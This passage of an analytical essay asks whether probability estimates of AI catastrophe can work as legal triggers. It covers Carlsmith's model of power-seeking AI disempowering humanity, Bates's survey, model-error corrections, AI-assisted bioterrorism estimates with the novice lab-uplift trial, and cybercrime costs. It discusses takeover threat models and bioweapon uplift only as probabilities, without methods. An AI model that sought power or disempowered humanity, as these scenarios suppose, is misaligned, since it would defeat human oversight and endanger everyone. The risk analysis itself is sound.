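Soares also objects that Carlsmith applied the chain to the wrong outcome. If many separate routes lead to disaster, catastrophe needs only one of them, while safety needs several things to go right together. He illustrates this with three conditions for surviving until 2070, using probabilities that he says are not his own:

- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
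- the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy (75%);
- researchers take the problem seriously and are competent (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Each probability looks as moderate as Carlsmith's, but moderate probabilities lowered the estimate of catastrophe in Carlsmith's model and raise it here, because here they are multiplied to get the chance of survival.

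Carlsmith replies that this works only if survival really requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. His reply can be put into numbers. Let s be the chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions fails. If meeting all three guarantees survival, the probability of catastrophe is

77.5% × (1 − s).

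The probability of catastrophe is 77.5% if s is zero and about 39% if s is 50%. It falls to 5% only if s is about 94%, which means that humanity would nearly always survive even without enough time, an easy problem or competent researchers. Someone who accepts the three probabilities but believes the risk is 5% has to defend that 94%. Writing out the chain for both catastrophe and survival is a useful check, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

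Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the probability of the argument's conclusion at about 30%, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith frames the question as whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, while Lifland would frame it as whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The answers can differ, because a world that reaches 2070 with dangerous systems still under shaky control has avoided catastrophe so far but isn't safe.

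A single step in a model can also contain several separate routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* systems seek power and do great damage. If each of a hundred systems independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least one would is 63%. A forecaster who pictures only one system will give far too low a number, and readers won't be able to detect the mistake from the wording of the premise.

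Carlsmith doubts that his premises miss most of the danger. He argues that nearly every account of a power-seeking catastrophe includes strong incentives, a hard technical problem and enormous damage. That seems right for the accounts people usually give, but it is less reassuring about routes nobody has thought of.

### Uncertain steps and Bates's 1.6%

So far each step has had a single probability. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked what happens when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. He used a version of Carlsmith's chain to survey 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The questions assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence and set no deadline for a catastrophe.

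Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gives 18.7%. When the same people estimated the probability of catastrophe directly, the average was 23.2%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, and multiply the six. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%, while the ordinary mean of the results was about 9.7%. Just over half of the results were below 3%. One small survey thus produced four estimates, three of which would meet a 5% trigger.

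A smaller example shows why the mean and the typical result separate. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and for each step the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 0.81% |
| One | 3 | 0.009% |
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the risk is below 1%. The mean is 9.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the one combination in which every step is likely. A low probability at one step divides the result by about a hundred, and the other steps can't make up for it because no probability can be higher than 100%. The typical result falls further below the mean as the number of steps increases and as their possible values range more widely.

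Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, but accepts that the remaining probability must include some very dangerous worlds. He compares this with buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the homes. The average risk of fire might be 10% a year, but each house's risk is either 1% or 50%, so it makes sense to find out who did the wiring. He would therefore spend more on learning which kind of world we live in and less on refining the average.

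That is good advice, but 1.6% is the risk in a typical simulation, not the probability of catastrophe. If an official can't tell which of the eight combinations is true, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 9.4%, just as the house buyer's chance of a fire is 10% until he learns who the electrician was. In about 5% of Bates's simulations the risk was 50% or more, and those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

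Critics also object to mixing different people's answers because it breaks up the consistently pessimistic views that produce the highest risks. Somebody who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others for the same reason, such as expecting AI to improve very suddenly. In the three-step example, if the steps are always either all likely or all unlikely, the risk is 72.9% half of the time and close to zero the other half, and the mean rises from 9.4% to 36%.

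In reply to a commenter, Bates checked how much shuffling mattered by keeping each person's six answers together. The geometric mean of the odds then gave about 2.3% instead of 1.6%, and the ordinary mean about 17.3% instead of 9.7%, so shuffling had removed nearly half of the mean risk. The choice of average made a bigger difference, a factor of six or seven with or without shuffling.

A few extreme answers also strongly affect the headline figure. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose from 1.6% to around 7%. Nobody can tell from the survey alone whether the low answers came from people who understood the question best or from people who had barely thought about it.

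The survey also can't show what the different "worlds" are, because Bates's method measures how far people disagree, not how uncertain each of them is. If all 42 people had put a step at 50%, the simulations would have shown no uncertainty about that step, whether people saw it as a coin toss or thought it was either almost certain or almost impossible and didn't know which. Only in the second case could research distinguish a safe world from a dangerous one.

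### The chance that the model is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. Their main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

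P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is correct. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times the reported figure.

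A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, because the model doesn't fit the case, or because someone makes an arithmetic error. If each of these three parts has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed.

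A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report claims, but if the report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be much higher. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses reduces this problem. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the estimate in the example drops to about two in a billion.

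This makes very low legal limits hard to apply. Suppose a legislature adopted the more lenient of Russell's limits, one in 100 million, and a company submitted a proof that its system's risk was one in a billion. With the error rates above, the official's estimate would be one in a million, a hundred times the limit. The company could fail to comply even if its proof were correct, because no single argument is reliable enough to bring the estimate below the limit.

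Courts face the same difficulty, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It mentions a physicist who cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ while speaking about fundamental physics at a conference on global catastrophes. A judge can't do much with such a number, because it is far more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. She would learn more by asking how the argument behind the number could fail.

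For higher estimates, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be small, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That holds if the argument is very likely to be sound, which is not the case for models of AI catastrophe. Suppose an official accepts Carlsmith's 5% but gives his way of dividing up the question only a 50% chance of being adequate. If the risk is 0.1% when the model fails, her overall estimate is about 2.6%. If that risk is 30%, her estimate is 17.5%. She has no model for choosing between these two risks, since both apply when the model is wrong, so she has to rely on the personal judgment that the model was meant to replace.

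### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators have also faced these problems. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the study as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by breaking the system into parts.

The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree runs backward from a failure, such as a pump that doesn't start, to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each part and combine the probabilities.

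Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But if a flood or a careless repair also has a one in 10,000 chance of disabling both at once, the probability of losing both is about a hundred times higher. As with Trump's nomination, the estimate depends more on the link between the steps than on the exact probability of any one step.

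The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had understated their uncertainty. The group blamed weak data and poor statistics, among other things. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

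The commission still kept the method, which the Lewis group had recommended using more widely. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open, coolant leaked out and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk when regulators were paying more attention to large pipe breaks, so its account of what was likely to go wrong was more useful than its total risk estimate.

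Comparisons between parts of a plant can be right even when the estimate of total risk is badly wrong, and the same is true of comparisons between policies. If one backup pump works nine times out of ten and another works half the time, an engineer can rank them without knowing how often a plant will need either.

The precedent only partly supports AI risk models. Engineers could test pumps and valves and record how often they failed, but nobody has a record of how often APS systems seek power. The classical method also assumes that people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers. It describes an adaptation for AI that traces paths from a system's abilities to possible harms and assigns broad bands of risk, with the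 assumptions written down. A regulator could use such bands to choose between safeguards, but they are too coarse to show whether a probability is 0.9% or 1.1%.

### Finding the disagreement

The best defense of multiplying out the steps is that it shows where people disagree, which is much of the reason Carlsmith gives for publishing numbers. In Bates's survey, the 14 self-described experts had an overall estimate of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. More than half of that difference comes from the step in which an AI system with the power to do serious damage goes on to disempower humanity. The experts gave that step a 76% chance, while the average for everyone was 57%.

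The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers show even more clearly what an aggregate estimate leaves out. The last two columns of this table give the answers of the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
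| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | no answer | 70% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** | **2%** | **2%** |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their lower overall estimate comes from the last three, especially from their confidence that people would stop the damage before it became permanent. As in the adversarial collaboration, the dispute is mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The comparison is imperfect because, as Carlsmith admits, the premises are loosely worded, so two people who give different numbers may have different events in mind.

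Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, for opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but expects serious trouble if they do. The engineer thinks the systems are very likely to arrive but that people will probably prevent the first great failure. Suppose a company then builds one, which makes the first premise certain, and neither changes their other answers. Wallace's estimate rises to about 17%, and the engineer's to only 2.5%. A 5% trigger would now halt training under Wallace's estimate but not under the engineer's, even though an official who had recorded only their original totals would have thought they agreed.

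## Estimates for biological misuse

An estimate of the risk of AI-assisted biological attack can use data at some of its steps. Governments count people with biology degrees, and researchers have estimated how many people past epidemics killed, whereas nobody has a record of how often AI systems seek power. Researchers have also surveyed specialists about biological risk from AI several times and run a large laboratory experiment that bears on it. If domain-level estimates make better legal triggers than aggregate ones, the difference should be apparent for biological misuse.

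### Righetti's six-parameter model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor makes and releases a virus that causes an epidemic. A lone actor here is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. An epidemic here is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

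It multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also manage everything outside the laboratory without anyone stopping them;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths that would follow.

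Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups. Where two figures appear below, the first is for today and the second assumes more capable AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in the laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
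| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Today about 20,000 biology PhDs could complete the work (150,000 × 20% × 67%). If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of an attack from this group is about 0.6% a year. Science graduates add 0.16% and everyone else 0.05%, for a total of about 0.8%. Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.16%. His computer simulation, which varies all the inputs, gives 0.15%.

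The figures for more capable AI assume that it has crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a controlled trial, access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The second is that AI helps people write attack plans that a panel of national security experts rates satisfactory. Multiplying the table's figures then gives about 1.1% a year, and the simulation gives 1.0%. PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk, but science graduates account for about 60% of the risk with more capable AI, because there are so many of them.

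Anyone can check which assumptions push the result over a legal threshold. Righetti doubles the rate at which people without PhDs try, because he expects more people to attempt something that has become easier. Without that doubling, the table's figures give about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Whether a 1% trigger applied would therefore depend on a guess about people's motives, which no test of an AI model could settle.

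Whether the law used a probability or an amount of harm would also matter. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year when AI crosses the two thresholds. If AI could also identify viruses likely to spread, the yearly probability would rise only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year because the epidemics would be worse. A trigger set at 1.5% a year would not be met in either case.

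### Where the data run out

The model has good data for its first and last inputs. Righetti can estimate the number of people in each group from education and wealth statistics, and the number of deaths from records of natural epidemics. Even so, the rarest events have a large effect on the death estimate. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the range falls to 0.4 to 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

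The reference class problem also affects the estimate of how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti first looked at past attempts to use chemical, biological and similar weapons, and judged which attackers might have chosen an epidemic if they could. That gave about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. He then looked at other violent acts, using attempts to assassinate US presidents as a rough guide, and got 0.1. He settled on 0.03, with a 90% interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold change in this rate across all groups changes the final estimate tenfold.

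Public records may also miss most attempts. They list about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

He bounded the chance of success outside the laboratory using presidential assassination plots and elaborate heists. Only two of 32 assassination plots injured the president (6%), while 18 of 23 heists succeeded (78%). To check how long would-be attackers might persist, he looked at data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. These comparisons are sensible ways to bound an unknown number, and he is open about how much judgment they require. But a company that received a halt order could reasonably ask why the official had based the estimate on heists rather than assassinations.

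*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams's account of the 2022 tournament's biological forecasts, shows that even a real base rate doesn't settle the probability. Participants most often estimated that a natural pathogen had killed more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period about once every 300 years. Several teams calculated that this rate implied a 20–24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biological risk experts, mostly because they thought modern medicine had made such epidemics less likely. For biological weapons, participants disagreed over whether to count suspected uses and failed attempts. Most counted only successful uses, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

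### A 1% trigger inside the intervals

Eleven reviewers, six of them specialists and five superforecasters, gave their own values for Righetti's model and then an overall estimate. These are the yearly probabilities of an epidemic from a lone actor, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Today | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers (medians) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

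Suppose a law imposed strict controls on AI models once this probability exceeded 1% a year. Both of Righetti's intervals include 1%, so on his figures an official couldn't rule out that the condition is already met, or that it would still be unmet after AI had crossed both thresholds. The reviewers' interval for today has 1% as its upper end, and their interval for more capable AI includes it.

If Righetti's uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount), his intervals imply about a 7% chance that the risk is above 1% today and about a 50% chance that it would be with more capable AI. An official could use that as a reason to prepare, but a 50% chance of exceeding 1% is a weak basis for a halt. Under the same assumption, the mean risk is about 0.35% today and 2.6% with more capable AI. In the second case, a 2% trigger would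 apply if the law used the mean but not if it used the median, which is about 1%.

The closeness of the reviewers' medians to Righetti's is weaker support for his figures than it appears. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Their individual answers also varied widely, and for some inputs two reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap. The median interval widened with each stage of the estimate, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

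The estimates differ less on how much AI raises the risk than on the level of risk. The probability rises about sevenfold in Righetti's estimates and sixfold in the reviewers', but only threefold in those of the six specialists alone. A regulator could use these figures to argue for safeguards before AI reaches the two thresholds, but not to show that the risk was 1.1% rather than 0.9%.

### The Homeland Security assessment

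The US government has tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism on a much larger scale. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which covered 28 disease agents. Like the Reactor Safety Study, it used event trees, but some branches represented attackers' choices, such as which agent to use, and experts supplied the probabilities.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the council told the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the flaws. A major objection was that the method treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like equipment failures, although terrorists watch the defenses and adapt to them.

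An event tree can understate risk if it ignores how attackers respond to defenses. Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, each with a 40% chance of success, and the tree gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If a new defense cuts one method's success rate to 10%, the tree's estimate of the overall chance of success falls from 40% to 25%. But an attacker who learns about the defense will use the other method, so the chance remains 40%.

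For the same reason, a safeguard on one company's AI model could look effective on paper while the people it was meant to stop switched to a model without one. Righetti partly allows for adaptation by raising the number of attempts when success becomes easier, but he chooses the size of the increase himself. He follows advice from the debate over such methods to keep the risk model simple and explain the reasoning behind it. A critic can therefore find the assumption that attempts double and remove it, which is hard to do in a model with thousands of branches.

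### Forecasts tied to what AI can do

Survey respondents can estimate how a risk would change if AI passed a particular test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems that come up in laboratory work. The superforecasters' results were similar.

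Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The specialists' estimate was therefore out of date almost as soon as they gave it. Applying their answers literally would have raised it from 0.3% to 1.5%, enough to activate a trigger set at 1%.

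A later survey suggests that this would have been a mistake, at least as a prediction of what specialists would think. Some months after o3 passed the test, the institute asked 77 forecasters about human-caused outbreaks in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. This was a different group, the event now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and the forecasters may have been counting on new safeguards. But if the earlier answers had been a reliable guide, the median should have been much nearer 1.5%. People seem to find a test result less alarming once it has happened and no disaster has followed. They may be right to be less alarmed, or they may just have got used to the result, and the surveys can't distinguish between the two.

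Specialists in the 2025 survey also estimated how much policies could reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. This is useful evidence for a legislature considering those measures, but a trigger that imposed them only when the estimate was above 1% would lift them once they had lowered the estimate, then impose them again when it rose, as with the imaginary licensing law.

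### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment has tested one step in the argument behind estimates for biological misuse, while no aggregate estimate has had such a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete safe tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not language models. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

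Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But people with the models got further through most of the steps and did somewhat better at growing cells. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

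So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. But the result is evidence against a very large effect. A standard 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about ten percentage points lower with language models to about seven points higher, which excludes the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is rough because his scenario allows three months and requires people to complete the whole process, while the trial simplified some steps and supplied the equipment and materials.

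The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for forecasts beforehand:

| Completed all three core tasks | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
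| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, gave the estimates furthest from the result. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but an official should hesitate before assuming that the best-qualified specialists will give the most accurate estimates. Specialists in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, but here they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory, so an official can't correct for both mistakes by raising or lowering every estimate.

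The 77 forecasters had also given the 0.3% estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of their answers narrowed considerably. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had expected new evidence to narrow their disagreement much less than that.

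The narrowing is harder to interpret. Forecasters may have agreed more because the trial had corrected their mistakes, or because people tend to move toward a group's answer when they see it. Parry and colleagues gave them the trial's results and the other forecasts together, so nobody can separate the two effects. A repeat could show half the forecasters only the trial's results, and show the rest the other forecasts as well.

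Forecasters in the survey also gave estimates for hypothetical trial results. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with them. A 1% trigger would therefore take effect between those two results. A legislature that accepted these answers could write the trial result into the law instead of the probability, and a company could then dispute the trial rather than the forecasters' beliefs.

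### Trials since 2025

The language models in the trial are now well over a year old. Righetti, who helped run the trial, notes in METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running at least two such trials a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. He accepts that this would leave some risk undetected for months and wouldn't work for models that a company can't withdraw after release.

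As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The closest evidence is a reanalysis of the original trial by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language model group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

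Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had received bad advice from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Forecasters who lowered their estimates because they thought beginners would lack the practical skill may have lowered them too far. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the reanalysis is a reason to expect a higher rate.

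Computer-based studies have found a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that contrasts this result with the laboratory trial. The gap between the two results is a reason not to substitute cheaper computer tests for laboratory ones, but it may narrow as people learn to use the models better.

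Companies have begun to run their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. The study involved no laboratory work and its result was not statistically significant, so it provides little evidence about the level of risk. But its design meets the requirement that aggregate estimates fall furthest short of, because it measures what one company's model would add. Like other marginal measures, though, it can make a model look safe by comparing it with a dangerous rival. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

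### How far the forecasters agree

Biological estimates look much more stable than aggregate ones if one compares only the medians. Righetti, his reviewers, the 2025 specialists and the later group of forecasters all put the yearly risk between 0.1% and 0.3%. Specialists and superforecasters also gave similar answers, whereas in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

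Part of that agreement is coincidence or comes from shared data. Righetti's figure covers only deliberate attacks by lone actors and counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys covered every human cause, and the later one explicitly included laboratory accidents, but their threshold was 100,000 deaths. These questions are so different that even two people with the same beliefs about the world should answer them differently. Righetti also used results from the institute's survey to build his model, so the estimates aren't independent.

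The forecasts behind these medians also varied widely. Before the forecasters learned the trial's results, the interquartile range for an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If a law set its trigger at 1%, at least a quarter of the forecasters would have put the risk at or above the trigger, and at least a quarter would have put it at 0.005% or lower. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial's results still disagreed widely. Their median was 0.18%, with an interquartile range from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

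Disagreement grows with the size of the disaster. These are the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament for harm from engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dead within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| More than 10% dead within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 4 |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey that produced the last two rows, and the organizers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk. The hundredfold gap is therefore poor evidence about the views of biologists in general. The pattern still makes sense, because past epidemics offer some guidance on outbreaks that kill millions of people but none on one that kills everybody. Narrowing a legal trigger from AI as a whole to biology helps only if the trigger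 also covers an event small enough for the data to be relevant.

The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, while the superforecasters expected about 0.2 such attacks. Yet the experts' probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times higher than the superforecasters'. The extinction question's later date could explain some of this, and so could a small chance of an extreme event, which would not show up in a median. Williams suggests that the experts may have been considering other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

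Biological risk is especially hard to explain publicly, because a good explanation could help an attacker. The tournament's organizers kept the questions about extinction and mass death from pathogens out of the debates and didn't ask for written reasons. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. His estimate relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of his reasoning, offering further details only to certain decision makers. The specialists he surveyed had split into two camps on a central part of the question. Courts can examine secret evidence in private, but the company under the order, its customers and independent scientists might never learn why the official had used 20% instead of 5%, even though using 5% would by itself cut the final probability by three quarters.

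## Estimates for cyberattack and loss of control

Criminals attack computers every day, and many victims report their losses. No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. If missing data were the only problem with aggregate estimates, estimates for cyberattack would work well as legal triggers, unlike estimates for loss of control.

### What cybercrime costs

Victims of online crime reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up 85% of the losses. The total covers only the million or so complaints the FBI received, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never file a complaint.

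Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of the best-known came from security companies, which have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. Their own estimate adds three parts:

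- about $200 billion that individuals lose directly, scaled up from a US survey;
- about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on recovery, scaled up from a British government survey;
- about $100 billion that organizations spend on additional defenses.

The worldwide figure is about 24 times the FBI's, but much of the gap comes from differences in what they cover. The FBI adds up the money that complainants reported losing. Lukosiute and colleagues also include losses in the rest of the world, unreported losses, and spending on repairs and prevention. They leave out stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations, which are harder to price.

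Suppose a law required new safeguards once AI added $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, a level that some companies already treat as a reason for extra precautions. If cybercrime now costs $500 billion a year, AI would have to raise that cost by 20% to trigger the law. At the low end of the interval, $100 billion, AI would have to double the cost. At the high end, $1 trillion, it would have to raise the cost by only 10%. The interval spans a factor of ten even though it describes harm that has already happened.

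An official would also struggle to tell when AI had added that much. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI. The FBI's total rose by more than 20% in a single year, but the cause could be better AI tools for criminals, more criminals, or more victims deciding to report. Counting defense spending as damage also means that if companies buy better protection because they fear AI, the measured cost goes up even when the protection works.

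### Small losses and rare disasters

Most of the $500 billion comes from a very large number of small crimes. WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, or 2% of the current annual total. A legislature worried about catastrophe wants to know about attacks much larger than WannaCry, and surveys of ordinary victims contain almost no information about those.

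The size of the largest losses also changes over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024.

A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarized on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid, defined as one that blacks out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. An attack that large would be 10,000 times rarer than the worst on record if each tenfold increase in size makes attacks ten times rarer, and 810,000 times rarer if each increase makes them thirty times rarer. As with the terrorism data, no physical law fixes how quickly attacks become rarer with size, and attackers can change that rate by finding a new method.

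Data on small attacks help researchers estimate how likely attackers are to complete the steps that small and large attacks share. Both may begin when an employee opens a malicious email, and researchers can measure how often such emails succeed. Nobody has a similar record of attackers keeping a national grid down for a week while engineers try to restore it.

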